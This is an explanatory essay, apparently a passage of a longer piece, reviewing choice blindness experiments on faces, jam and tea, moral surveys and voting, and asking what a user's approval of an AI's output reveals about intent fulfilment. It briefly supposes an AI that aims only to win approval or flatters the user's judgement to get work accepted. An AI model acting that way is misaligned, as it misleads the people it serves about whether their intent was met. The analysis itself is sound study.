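# Choice blindness and people endorsing outcomes they never chose

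## What endorsement after the fact is meant to show

In choice blindness experiments, a participant picks one of two options, the experimenter covertly hands over the other, and the participant often accepts it and explains why they chose it. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden introduced the method in 2005 with pairs of photographed faces. Researchers still disagree over whether participants fail to notice the swap or notice it and say nothing. The finding bears on how much a person's approval of a piece of work reveals about whether it is what they asked for, a practical question that the spread of AI systems has made common.

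A tenant whose boiler has been broken for three weeks asks an AI system to write to her landlord. She has in mind a letter about her small son, who has been sleeping in his coat. The AI writes one that leads with the repair clause in the lease, proposes a rent cut, and mentions the child in the last paragraph. She reads it and says, "Yes, that's what I wanted." Does her "yes" show that the AI did what she intended?

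The tenant is the principal, the person the AI acts for and whose intention it is supposed to carry out. Intent fulfilment means that the output matches what the principal wanted when giving the instruction. Endorsement is the principal's acceptance of an output after seeing it. The tenant endorsed a letter that did not fulfil her intent, at least in its emphasis, and this could have happened in several ways. While the AI was writing, she may have forgotten what she meant to stress. She may have noticed the difference and decided that it was not worth asking for another draft. Or she may have read the lease clause and found it the better argument, so that she now wants something she did not want before. In each case, her "yes" would sound the same as if she had got the letter she had imagined.

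This matters because one influential approach to AI safety judges a system by its principal's wishes. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its principal wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines the closely related "agent alignment problem" as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. The two definitions apply differently to the tenant's letter. Under Christiano's, an AI that misread her request while doing its best for her would be intent aligned, even though it failed to fulfil her intent. The 2018 definition concerns behaviour, and by that measure the letter is at least a partial failure. Her "yes" is more direct evidence about whether the letter fulfilled her intent than about what the AI was trying to do, because a system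 that aimed only to win her approval could have got the same answer.

Under either formula, part of the aim's appeal is that a developer can ask the principal whether it was met. The developer can show the tenant the letter and ask whether it does what she intended. If the standard were instead the long-run good of humanity, it would not be obvious whom to ask about a single letter to a landlord. Asking the principal is a good check only to the extent that people endorse what fulfils their intentions and reject what doesn't. If people readily endorse things they did not ask for, a system could often miss their intentions and still have a high approval rate, and its users would be badly placed to complain.

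### Silence, approval and reasons

Endorsement can take three forms. The tenant might endorse the letter silently, by sending it without comment. She might state her approval, as she did. Or she might defend the letter with reasons, for example by saying that it suits her because a landlord will ignore a sad story but not a clause he signed.

Silence is poor evidence of approval, because people let things pass when they are in a hurry, did not read to the end or dislike asking twice. Stated approval is a little better, though "yes" is easy to say and many people say it out of habit. A reasoned defence looks far stronger than either. To give one, the tenant must have read the letter, picked out a feature of it and connected that feature with something she wanted the letter to achieve. Someone who was merely being agreeable might be expected to run out of things to say when asked to go on.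 A listener can also check her reasons, by seeing whether the letter does lead with the lease and judging whether that would serve the purpose she names.

All of this assumes that the tenant bases her reasons on what she wanted before the letter arrived. If she could instead construct equally good reasons from the letter and some general knowledge of landlords, her defence would show that the letter is defensible, which is worth knowing, but not that she ever meant to ask for it.

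### The stockings experiment

Doubts about that supposition long predate AI assistants. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), University of Michigan psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. Their article combined a review of earlier research with small studies of their own.

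The best known of these came about by accident. Nisbett and Wilson had been trying, without success, to influence people's opinions of garments by changing how the garments smelled. In what was presented as a consumer survey at a store, they asked 52 passers-by to examine four pairs of nylon stockings and say which was of the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everybody denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misheard the question or that the interviewer was mad. Nisbett and Wilson did not claim to know why position mattered, but they guessed that people had carried over a shopper's habit of holding off on the first items they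 see in favour of later ones.

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of the answers matters more here than their explanation of the effect. They proposed that when people say what caused a choice, they judge how plausible a given cause would be, using theories about behaviour taken mostly from their culture, rather than remembering the process. Knit, sheerness and weave are plausible reasons for liking a pair of stockings, whereas its place on a table is not. Making this judgement may feel like introspection. In their example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, found the obvious answer, and checked that the people he most dislikes were absent. On this account, people do sometimes give the true cause, but only because the general theory happens to fit their case.

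The tenant's remark about landlords and signed clauses could well be this kind of answer. A neighbour who had read the letter, but never heard what the tenant wanted from it, could have said the same thing.

The stockings experiment shows an effect of position across a group, but it cannot show that any one person's stated reason was wrong. If position had made no difference, about thirteen of the 52 would still have picked the rightmost pair, and the results cannot distinguish such people from those whom position swayed. Because the pairs were identical, a shopper who said that hers felt smoother was mistaken about the stockings, but she may have been right that she chose them because they felt smoother to her. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar concession, writing that position may have been necessary to the choice without being sufficient, in which case people could have been correct that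 some other factor counted for more. They also allowed that some people may have denied the role of position to avoid looking foolish.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, goes further. It argues that sceptics fault people for not knowing the psychological causes of a decision process, when the proper object of introspection is the process itself. It also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back after the event. On this view, a shopper who reports that she compared the pairs and settled on the smoothest might be introspecting well, even if she doesn't know what decided the comparison. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that nobody can introspect on a decision. It is less help to somebody who wants to rely on the tenant's reasons, because she is very likely looking back and reasoning when she gives them.

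The passers-by who chose stockings knew which pair they had picked, though they may not have known why. The tenant's "yes" is a claim about what she wanted, and people can remember a wish accurately even if they explain it very badly. So even if Nisbett and Wilson were right about everything, their argument would weaken the reasoned defence but not the bare statement "that's what I wanted". Testing that statement requires a record of what the person wanted, made before the outcome appeared.

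### What a covert swap makes testable

Research that might have filled the first gap stalled. Nisbett and Wilson's own test was to compare participants' explanations with the guesses of observers who had only a general description of the situation. If the participants did no better than the observers, there would be no need to assume they had a private source of information. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) recount how this research became mired in disputes over what "access" and "process" meant, until the psychologist Peter White judged in 1987 that the original proposal was, for the time being, untestable. Johansson and colleagues think researchers had nothing to compare, because no one could say what a genuine report of one's reasons looks like or, therefore, how an invented one should differ from it. They also found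 the stockings task strange. The method required experimenters to know and control the real cause of a choice, and Johansson and colleagues saw the use of identical stockings as a sign of how hard that is to do with ordinary goods.

A swap gets around the difficulty. In a swap trial, the experimenter covertly replaces the participant's choice or answer with another. The participant picks option A, receives option B as if it were A, and then explains the choice. The experimenter doesn't need to know why the participant preferred A, only that they did, and this is recorded before they explain it. In *Choice Blindness*, a short account of the method, the Lund researchers describe this as separating people's decisions from the outcomes they receive. They wanted to do this because anyone who studies what people mean by "intending" or "deciding" cannot take those people's reports at face value.

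A swap can prove an individual's stated reason wrong. Johansson and colleagues describe a participant who chose the picture of a dark-haired woman, received the other picture, and explained the choice by saying they loved blondes. Blonde hair cannot have drawn the participant to the first face. Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely give reasons that cannot be the real ones.

Many reasons given after a swap are less clear-cut. "She has kind eyes" might be true of both women, so the participant may be accurately reporting why they chose the first. Johansson and colleagues consider this explanation strained, given how well the reasons often fit the face in hand. Still, only a reason that names something unique to the swapped-in option is enough by itself to show that the participant isn't giving their original reason. To count as confabulation, the reason must also be sincere.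 A participant who noticed the swap and made up a reason to oblige the experimenter is not confabulating, but the transcript may look the same.

In a commentary printed with the paper by Johansson and colleagues, James Moore and Patrick Haggard of University College London welcomed the method for making it easier to tell real reasons from confabulated ones, and then asked whether all introspection is detached from reality in the same way. A swap can show that people are able to give reasons for a choice they never made. But to infer that they produce reasons by the same means when nobody has tampered with the outcome, researchers also need to compare the answers people give with and without a swap.

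Experimenters must also decide what counts as noticing. The plainest sign is a concurrent report, in which the participant objects during the trial on which the swap occurs ("that isn't the one I picked"). In a retrospective report, the participant says after the experiment that they had noticed a swap, or correctly identifies the swapped trials. The Lund researchers collected both kinds, using interviews at the end of the session for the retrospective reports. The UCF Pressbooks textbook *Thinking and Intelligence* describes retrospective cases in which a participant first justifies having chosen the switched face and only afterwards voices a suspicion that it was the wrong picture. Such a participant has given the most persuasive form of endorsement to a choice that, by their own later account, they doubted.

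An unreported swap is one that the participant does not mention at the time, whether or not they noticed it. The term is more cautious than "choice blindness", which implies that they did not notice. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) defines choice blindness as the finding that participants often fail to notice the mismatch and also endorse the opposite of what they chose. An experimenter can observe the endorsement directly but has to infer the failure to notice from the absence of an objection. Asking participants afterwards does not fully solve this, because someone who has just learned of a trick may prefer to say that they saw through it.

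The tenant could also object at either point. She might complain on first reading that the letter doesn't mention her son until the last paragraph, or she might tell a friend a week later that it was never quite the letter she had in mind. A developer who counts only immediate complaints would record the second case as a success.

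## Experiments that swapped faces, foods and practical choices

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, told 120 people that they were taking part in a study of choice and facial attractiveness. Each participant looked at 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women and pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. After six of the choices, the experimenter asked why they had chosen that face. In three of those six, the experimenter had swapped the photographs, so the participant answered while holding the one they had turned down.

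The researchers swapped the photographs using a card trick, with advice from a magician. On swap trials, a card showing the other face was hidden behind each photograph. After the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid a hidden card across the table, covering the photograph the participant had seen with the sleeve of his moving arm. The participant picked up the card about two seconds after the faces disappeared from view and began to explain the choice.

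Johansson and colleagues varied the viewing time and the similarity of the faces, since either might make a swap easier to catch. Participants could look at each pair for two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked. The swapped pairs came from either a set of fairly similar faces or a set of dissimilar ones. Fifteen other people rated the resemblance within each pair from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar), and the average was 5.7 for the similar set and 3.4 for the dissimilar one. The researchers excluded two participants who noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 118 people with three swaps each, or 354 swaps in total.

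### How many people objected

Participants reported a problem at the time on 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. The researchers counted any sign that a participant thought something had gone wrong, even if the participant did not say that the faces had changed places. Even in the easiest condition, with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, the rate was no higher than 27%.

People with unlimited time caught more swaps than people with a time limit, but those given five seconds caught no more than those given two. The similarity of the two faces made no measurable difference to detection, which counts against the simplest explanation, that people confused two women who looked alike. Haste does not explain the result well either. Most participants given two seconds said afterwards that they had had enough time, and the two-second group chose each face about as often as the group with unlimited time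 did.

After the experiment, the researchers asked increasingly specific questions about what participants had thought of it, whether they had found anything odd about it, and whether they had noticed anything strange about the pictures. Later they revealed the trick and asked again. Anyone who now said they had noticed something could look through their photographs and pick out the swapped ones. If the interviewers had stopped at the question about oddness, they would have obtained only one retrospective report. Concurrent and retrospective reports together eventually covered at most 26% of swaps across all conditions, and roughly half of those reports came from people who had not reported the swap at the time.

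Johansson and colleagues counted a correct pick as a detection even when the participant also wrongly pointed to photographs that had not been swapped. Their total of detections may therefore include some lucky guesses. It also leaves out anyone who noticed a swap but kept denying it, a possibility that later studies tested directly.

The researchers thought that even 26% overstated how often unsuspecting people notice a swap, because somebody who catches one becomes suspicious and starts checking. They therefore also calculated the rate after excluding every trial that followed a participant's first detection.

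Suppose ten people see three swaps each. Eight notice none, and two notice all three. The raw detection rate is six in thirty, or 20%. With the correction, each of the two noticers contributes only one trial, while the other eight still contribute three each. That makes two detections in 26 swaps, or just under 8%.

The correction is sound if catching the first swap put the two people who noticed it on their guard. If they were just more observant than the rest and would have caught all three swaps anyway, discarding their later trials gives too much weight to less observant people, and 8% is too low. The true rate could easily lie between the two figures, so it makes sense to look at both.

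The researchers give detection rates before and after the correction for some earlier computer versions of the task. In these, the two pictures changed places on the screen while the participant was moving the cursor and a flash of colour distracted them. In one version, 22 people chose between women's faces in 30 trials, five of which included a swap. They detected 32% of the swaps, or 20% after the correction, and nine of them never noticed any. In another, 18 people chose between men's faces and detected 37%, or 29% after the correction. An eye tracker used in that version showed that participants looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, so a failure to look does not explain why they missed swaps.

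Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps at once if the task had been to look for them. On this view, detection rates were low because people do little to check a result they have no reason to distrust. Similarly, the tenant may be quite capable of seeing that her letter differs from what she had in mind, but she reads it as the letter she asked for.

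People also overestimate their ability to notice swaps. Before revealing the trick, the researchers described an experiment with covert swaps to participants who had shown no sign of noticing any, and asked whether they would notice the swaps in such an experiment. Of these participants, 84% said they would. A user's assurance that they would have spotted a wrong output is therefore weak evidence, at least if they have never been tested.

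### What the reasons can prove

The researchers expected people's explanations of choices they had not made to be shorter, vaguer and less certain, with less feeling and perhaps some nervous laughter. Raters who did not know which trials had been swapped scored each explanation for emotion, detail and certainty on a five-point scale, and found no difference between swapped and unswapped trials. The amount of laughter and the number of people who could give no reason did not differ either. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those explanations.

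The explanations were short, averaging 38 characters after a swap and 33 without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. "She has nice eyes and a friendly smile" is 38 characters long. An answer that short leaves little room for doubt or vagueness to show.

In their 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues dealt with this problem by getting some people to talk for longer. They repeated the face task with 80 new participants, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. The experimenter encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute by nodding, smiling and asking what else they had thought of. These explanations averaged 97 words, against 20 for the others. The researchers compared explanations from undetected swaps with those from unswapped trials by counting kinds of words and by using latent semantic analysis, a statistical technique that compares texts by their patterns of word use.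 They again found very few differences.

This weakens one reason for trusting a detailed endorsement, the assumption that a person who never wanted the thing would soon run out of things to say. But it does not show that people produce true and invented explanations in the same way, because explanations produced differently can still be equally long and use much the same words.

The content of the explanations is more informative than their style. Johansson and colleagues sorted the explanations from the 2005 swaps into eight categories, from the most clearly confabulated (reasons that fit only the swapped-in face) to the most clearly truthful (reasons that fit only the face the participant had chosen). An explanation went into either of these two categories only if all three raters agreed.

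Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* quotes a man who said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Like the participant who claimed to love blondes, he gave a reason that cannot explain his original choice.

Other participants gave a reason that fitted only the original face. For example, a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman might say they chose her because she smiled. Johansson and colleagues call this an unquestionable case of truthful report, which seems too strong. The remark shows that the participant still remembered something about the first face, but the smile may not have been the reason for the choice. Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about whether people know the causes of their choices apply here as much as in the stockings experiment.

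Remarks of this kind count against the idea that people accept swaps because they have forgotten what they chose. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) tested that explanation in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 women's faces seemed on a ten-point scale, and then to explain some of the ratings. The researchers had altered three of the ratings they showed participants by three points each. Participants missed nearly 41% of these changes. Yet when they were told that some ratings had been altered and asked for the original ones, they gave the altered figure in only 3% of cases. They remembered their original ratings no better where they had noticed the change than where they had missed it. Many evidently had a usable memory of the original rating but did not consult it until asked.

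That is mildly encouraging for a developer. If the tenant still remembers what she first wanted, "What did you have in mind before you saw this?" may be a better question than "Is this what you wanted?" But a rating on a scale is much simpler than an idea for a letter, and the participants knew by then that there was something to look for.

Generic reasons, such as "because she has a nice face", are as ambiguous as the remark about kind eyes, since they could apply to either woman. Johansson and colleagues still classify them as "simple" or "relational" confabulation, because the participant gave them in direct response to a face they had not chosen. The researchers also place "I simply love this girl" towards the confabulated end, because they consider strong feeling about the wrong woman a more severe mismatch. But the feeling could have carried over from the original choice, and the remark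 mentions no feature that could be checked against the photographs.

The method has no equivalent test for ordinary trials. When the photographs haven't been swapped, participants are holding the face they chose, so any reason that fits one also fits the other. The researchers therefore cannot say how often people in these trials simply describe the card they are holding. They raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reporting is the claim that needs to be argued for. Their results are compatible with this, but also with the view that people usually remember their reasons and improvise only when the evidence in front of them is false.

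The tenant's defence of her letter resembles the remark about earrings, because the letter she first had in mind did not open with the clause she praised. She may be accurately describing why she likes the letter now, but she is not describing what she wanted when she gave the instruction.

### Jam and tea

People may see faces as wholes and struggle to say how they differ. If so, the results of the card experiments might reflect how people perceive faces more than how they make choices. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, therefore moved the swap to a supermarket in Lund. They posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea, and recruited 180 shoppers aged 16 to 80. Each shopper compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, and the researchers swapped either the jam or the tea.

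The experimenters made the trick jars by gluing two small containers together, bottom to bottom, with a lid at each end and a paper wrapper over the join. Each jar held one flavour at the top and the other at the bottom, and the two jars started with opposite flavours on top. A shopper tasted jam from the first jar. While one experimenter asked for a rating, the other screwed the lid back on and turned the jar upside down. They did the same with the second jar. The shopper then chose a jam, tasted it again and explained what was good about it, but this second taste was of the flavour they had rejected.

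The researchers had chosen the flavours after asking other people to rate how similar they were, again from 1 (very different) to 10 (very similar). The most similar jams, blackcurrant and blueberry, scored 5.1. Ginger and lime scored 4.1, and cinnamon-apple and grapefruit scored 4.0. Among the teas, apple pie paired with honey scored 4.7, caramel and cream paired with cinnamon scored 3.6, and mango paired with Pernod, which smells of aniseed, scored 3.25.

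Hall and colleagues counted three kinds of response as detection:

| Response to the swap | Jam | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Objected straight after tasting or smelling the wrong sample | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Claimed at the end of the experiment to have noticed | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Said only that the sample seemed different the second time, for example stronger or sweeter | 12.4% | 11.5% |

Together these come to about a third of the swaps. Counting the last row is generous, because those shoppers noticed a change in taste or smell without realising that they had the wrong product. Without them, the rate is about one in five. The first row matters most for endorsement, because about six shoppers in seven accepted the jam or tea they had rejected when it reached them.

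Unlike in the face experiment, shoppers detected more swaps in the least similar pair of each product than in the most similar. Even with the least similar pairs, cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam and mango and Pernod tea, no more than a fifth objected at once, and fewer than half detected the swap by any of the three criteria. People were also more likely to detect a jam swap if they had rated the two samples further apart, which suggests that a stronger preference offers some protection against choice blindness, but there was no such relationship for tea.

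Many shoppers may have missed the swaps because they could not tell the samples apart. At the end of each test, Hall and colleagues asked them how easy it was to tell the two samples apart. On a ten-point scale, the average answer was 7.3 for jam and 8.0 for tea. Shoppers who had missed a swap did not differ significantly in their ratings from those who had met none, though for tea the difference fell just short of significance. They were also about as confident in their choice as the others. These ratings suggest that people thought the flavours were distinct, but a blind tasting would have been a stricter test of whether they could tell them apart. The similarity scores from the earlier raters are better evidence, since those people had no choice to defend.

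Half the shoppers knew beforehand that they would receive a jar or packet of whatever they chose. The researchers expected these shoppers to pay more attention and catch more swaps, since missing one could mean going home with the wrong product. The gift made no difference to how often shoppers detected jam swaps, but those expecting a gift detected 19.6% of tea swaps, compared with 46.3% among those who were not.

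Hall and colleagues offer two explanations. A gift may make people more obliging and less inclined to complain. Or perhaps shoppers with nothing to gain claimed to notice more than they had, whereas those who wanted the right tea had a reason to be accurate. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely. Neither explains why the gift mattered for tea and not for jam, and I would not conclude much from a difference that appeared in only one of two products. A gift of this size did not make people more likely to object.

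### Choices that matter more

Choosing a jam matters little, and people might notice more swaps if they cared more about the choice. Hall and colleagues, who connect this objection with Moore and Haggard's commentary, reply that it would count against almost all psychological research on decisions. It may well do so, but then that research needs the same caution. They accept that there is a limit, saying that nobody would leave the altar with a stranger and fail to notice, but they argue that a great many choices fall between jam and marriage in importance.

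Hall and colleagues mention then-unpublished work in which people made hypothetical choices between products described by lists of good and bad points, such as a laptop with a low price and a short battery life. The researchers then altered the lists extensively, and participants discussed their choice without noticing. These choices are closer to the tenant's than choices between faces or flavours are, because the differences were in words and easy to state. McLaughlin and Somerville applied the method to pensions in *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013), because choosing a pension is an economically significant decision. They also examined whether the complexity of the decision and a person's attitude to risk affected the result, and analysed the reasons participants gave when they missed the swap.

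Eyewitness identification differs from all of these because it has a right answer. In the study described in *This is the person you selected* (2014), experimenters showed witnesses a different face from the one they had identified. Even in a questionnaire at the end, 39.8% of participants showed no sign of having noticed. Witnesses who had identified the right person were more likely than those who had made a mistake to say afterwards that they had noticed a swap. If that holds for other judgements, principals with a clear idea of what they want should be less likely than those with a vague idea to be satisfied with something else.

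A developer who tells users to check carefully may help them only a little. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found that warned participants detected swapped identifications sooner but did not detect more of them overall. This is a reason to be less sure than Johansson and colleagues were that people would catch nearly every swap if they knew to look. Earlier detection is still useful, since it helps the tenant more to object before she sends her letter than a week later.

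Making the choice more personal may not help either. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that young people were no better at detecting swaps when the choice was more relevant to them. One speculation in the paper is that personal relevance might help only when a choice is more ambiguous than the ones in these experiments.

Researchers have also begun to study choice blindness in professions where mistakes can have serious consequences. *Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (2026), published online in *Human Factors* in April, examines its impact in applied military contexts. The abstract defines choice blindness as a failure to detect that a choice has been changed. That definition would exclude an officer who noticed the change but kept quiet out of deference, even though the wrong option would still go forward under that officer's name.

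A swap experiment can show that someone accepted an option they had rejected, but not what they privately noticed. The Lund researchers think that silent noticing explains little of their data. By 2006, according to *Choice Blindness*, they had tested about 470 people and classed about 790 swaps as undetected. It would be odd for so many people to feign surprise when they learned of the trick. Even if this argument is right, it doesn't show how people behave when a great deal depends on the outcome. Experimenters can offer a jar of jam as an incentive, but they can hardly let someone retire on the wrong pension as a test.

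## Experiments that swapped opinions, and what people believed afterwards

People ought to notice a swapped opinion more easily than a swapped face or jam. Participants in the face experiments had seen each woman for a few seconds and had no reason to care about her. Someone who thinks the state should not read private email probably thought so long before the experiment. If a researcher hands that person a form on which they seem to favour surveillance, they may remember marking it differently. Even if they don't, they can compare the form with what they think now.

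Opinion surveys are also closer to the way a principal uses an AI. The participant puts a position in writing, as the tenant did when she typed her request, and later judges whether a piece of text expresses it. This is easier for the survey participant, because a mark on a scale specifies a position more fully than a request specifies a letter. The tenant may not have said how the letter should open, for example.

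### A moral survey that reversed itself

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people walking through a park and asked them to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Of these, 81 rated their agreement with general moral principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The other 79 rated their agreement with statements on specific issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email and the sheltering of immigrants whom the state had ordered to leave. Everyone used a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

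The researchers had printed some of the statements on a slip of paper and stuck it lightly to the first page, where it hid reversed versions of the same statements. To reach the second page, the participant folded the first over the back of the clipboard, where a patch of stronger glue pulled off the slip. When the participant turned back, their marks were unchanged, but some of the statements now had the opposite meaning. For example, a person who had given a 9 to the statement that email surveillance should be forbidden now found a 9 beside the statement that it should be permitted.

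The experimenter asked each participant to read three answers aloud, two of which had been reversed, and to explain them. After each reading, the experimenter summed up the position ("so you do agree that ...") to make sure the participant understood it before defending it.

Participants who had rated principles corrected about 34% of the swaps on the spot, and retrospective reports brought the total to 44%. (The paper gives both 8% and 10.6% for the retrospective reports.) Those who had rated specific issues corrected 49% on the spot and 50% in all. In the first face experiment, people reported only 13% of swaps at the time, so having an opinion beforehand seems to help people notice a swap, though the two tasks also differ in other ways. Still, 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed answers.

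Hardly anyone who objected suspected a trick. They assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Similarly, a user whose AI has misunderstood a request might decide that the request was badly worded.

The researchers had expected people to miss more reversals of abstract principles, which leave room for exceptions. The difference in immediate corrections came mainly from politically active participants, who noticed more reversals when the survey dealt with current issues. For other participants, it made little difference whether the statement was abstract or concrete.

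Strength of opinion mattered more, but only when the researchers measured it issue by issue. The further a rating was from the middle of the scale, the more likely the participant was to correct the reversal. Participants still let 31.4% of the reversals pass when they had originally chosen a 1 or a 9. The researchers point out that the design makes this pattern hard to interpret, because reversing a statement turns a 1 into a 9 but a 4 only into a 6. The larger change, rather than the stronger opinion, may have alerted people with extreme views. How strong participants considered their moral opinions to be in general did not predict corrections.

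To check whether people who accepted a reversed statement had simply misread it and defended their original view, three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers the researchers had reversed. They placed each explanation on the same nine-point scale. For accepted swaps, their placements closely followed the reversed rating (a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.59 between explanations and ratings for unaltered answers). In at least one of their swaps, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original position so clearly that all three raters agreed on it, which misreading cannot explain.

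Hall and colleagues discuss two ways of playing down this result. One is to say that people have no real attitude towards something if they will defend the opposite moments later. The researchers find this unattractive because it implies that half of all Swedes have no articulate views on the most prominent moral questions of the day. The other is to say that the scale failed to capture what people thought. But the survey was fairly typical, and the accepted swaps moved answers by an average of 4.4 points out of nine. Researchers routinely draw conclusions from much smaller differences.

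Most people can see something on both sides of a question like surveillance, so a less drastic possibility is that the side they put into words depends on the form in front of them. If so, participants believed what they said about catching terrorists rather than making it up, though it cannot have been why they had rated surveillance as something to forbid. Similarly, if the tenant has always thought both that her son's cold nights matter and that a signed lease is hard to argue with, she would sincerely defend either letter.

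### Voters in the last weeks of a campaign

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tested voters in Malmö and Lund late in Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, when a left-wing and a right-wing coalition were in a close race. Participants first marked on a 100-millimetre line which coalition they meant to vote for and how firmly. They then rated 12 policies on which the coalitions disagreed, such as raising the petrol tax and putting a time limit on healthcare benefits.

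The experimenter watched 113 of the participants mark their answers and secretly filled in a second answer sheet for each that favoured the other side. The experimenter hid this sheet under a notebook, then placed the notebook on the finished survey. When the experimenter lifted the notebook, the false answers stayed behind, glued over the real ones. An average of 6.8 answers per person were altered, each by about 36 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Another 47 participants kept their own answers.

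Participants gave reasons for about four altered answers each and corrected 22% of the altered answers. Neither political engagement nor certainty predicted who made corrections, and people caught large alterations no more often than small ones. Only one person suspected that the experimenter had tampered with the survey.

Next, the experimenter and the participant added up which coalition the answers favoured. For 92% of those with altered surveys, the total favoured the opposing coalition, and every one of them accepted it. They had little reason to reject the total, because they had already let most of the altered answers stand and could watch the addition being done. Their acceptance of the total therefore shouldn't be counted as a separate endorsement from their acceptance of the answers.

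Finally, participants marked their voting intention again. Those with altered surveys moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the side that the false total favoured, while those with genuine surveys moved 1.7 millimetres towards theirs. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of the first group were open to changing sides, and contrast this with polls in which about 10% of the electorate was undecided between the coalitions. The 48% has several components:

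| Change in voting intention | Share of those with altered surveys |
|---|---|
| Switched from one coalition to the other | 10% |
| Went from supporting a coalition to being undecided | 19% |
| Went from being undecided to supporting a coalition | 6% |
| Undecided both before and after | 12% |

The last group did not change category, and about 18% of these participants were undecided before the experimenter altered anything. That leaves 29% who started on one side and either became undecided or switched to the other. This is still a large effect for a manipulation that took a few minutes and used a glued sheet of paper, but it is smaller than it appears from the headline comparison.

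Many people accepted the false survey total without changing their vote. One participant was relieved not to be a social democrat after all when they learned the total was false. About half of those who did not change their vote cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before. This gave them something outside the survey to check the result against, which may be why the total did not sway them.

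The result does not seem to hold everywhere. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. In the United States, experimenters covertly made people's answers about the candidates more moderate. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that these people then saw themselves as more open to the other side, "at least momentarily". The experimenters had flattered them by presenting the false answers as a sign of an open mind, and the paper acknowledges that people might have reacted differently to a suggestion that they were wishy-washy. An AI that praises the user's judgement while handing over its work may likewise make the user more willing to accept that work.

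In both Swedish experiments, the researchers explained the trick as soon as the session ended. This was fair to the participants, who might otherwise have voted based on an opinion the experiment had given them, but nobody could then tell how long the new opinions would have lasted.

### Choosing the rejected face again

Psychologists have long believed that people come to like a thing more because they chose it. In the usual experiment, participants rate some paintings, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate them all again. The chosen painting's rating typically rises and the rejected one's falls. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the same pattern appears when participants choose after both sets of ratings, so the choice cannot have caused the change. A single rating is an imprecise measure of how much someone likes a painting. The choice gives further information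 about a preference the person already had, and the second rating may simply have measured that preference better.

A swap avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which option the participant will believe they chose. Johansson and colleagues used the card trick on 40 people, then showed them the same pairs of faces again, without the trick. When participants had received the face they chose, they chose it again 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice 56.6% of the time. That figure was 82.5% for swaps they reported at some point and 43.8% for the rest, so after an unreported swap, participants chose the face they had first turned down more often than not.

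The gap between 82.5% and 43.8% may exaggerate the effect of missing a swap, because people with a clear favourite are probably more likely both to notice a swap and to choose the same face again. The comparison between 93.3% and 56.6% avoids this problem because it includes every swap, whether or not the participant reported it.

Participants also looked at the swapped-in face for longer while explaining their supposed choice, and people tend to like things more after seeing them more. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues therefore showed one group the rejected face for ten seconds without pretending that they had chosen it. This group stuck with their first choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for those who went through the swap. Longer viewing may have had some influence, but it does not explain the whole effect.

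Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, raise another objection. In the first experiment, participants rated both faces for attractiveness straight after explaining their choice, and always rated the supposedly chosen one first. Participants saving effort might have rated the first face higher and then stayed consistent with that rating. This is a reasonable worry about the ratings, but the second experiment by Johansson and colleagues had none, and participants were still much less likely to repeat their choice after a swap than without one.

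Johansson and colleagues think that people treat their own past behaviour as evidence of what they like, which psychologists call self-perception. A participant who is holding a photo of a face and believes they picked it would conclude that they find the face attractive, and later choose accordingly. The main rival explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people change their preferences to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. The two theories make nearly identical predictions, and the face experiments do not show which is right. Self-perception would apply equally well to the tenant, who could infer her preference from the sent letter and her own "yes".

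### Political attitudes a week later

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, delayed telling participants that their answers had been altered, to test whether any resulting changes in attitude would last. In their first experiment, 140 people at Lund University rated 12 policy proposals on a tablet by marking a line from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The experimenter then went over four answers with each participant, including two that the software had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Participants could correct any answer by pressing a button marked "change", but they accepted 51.6% of the altered answers.

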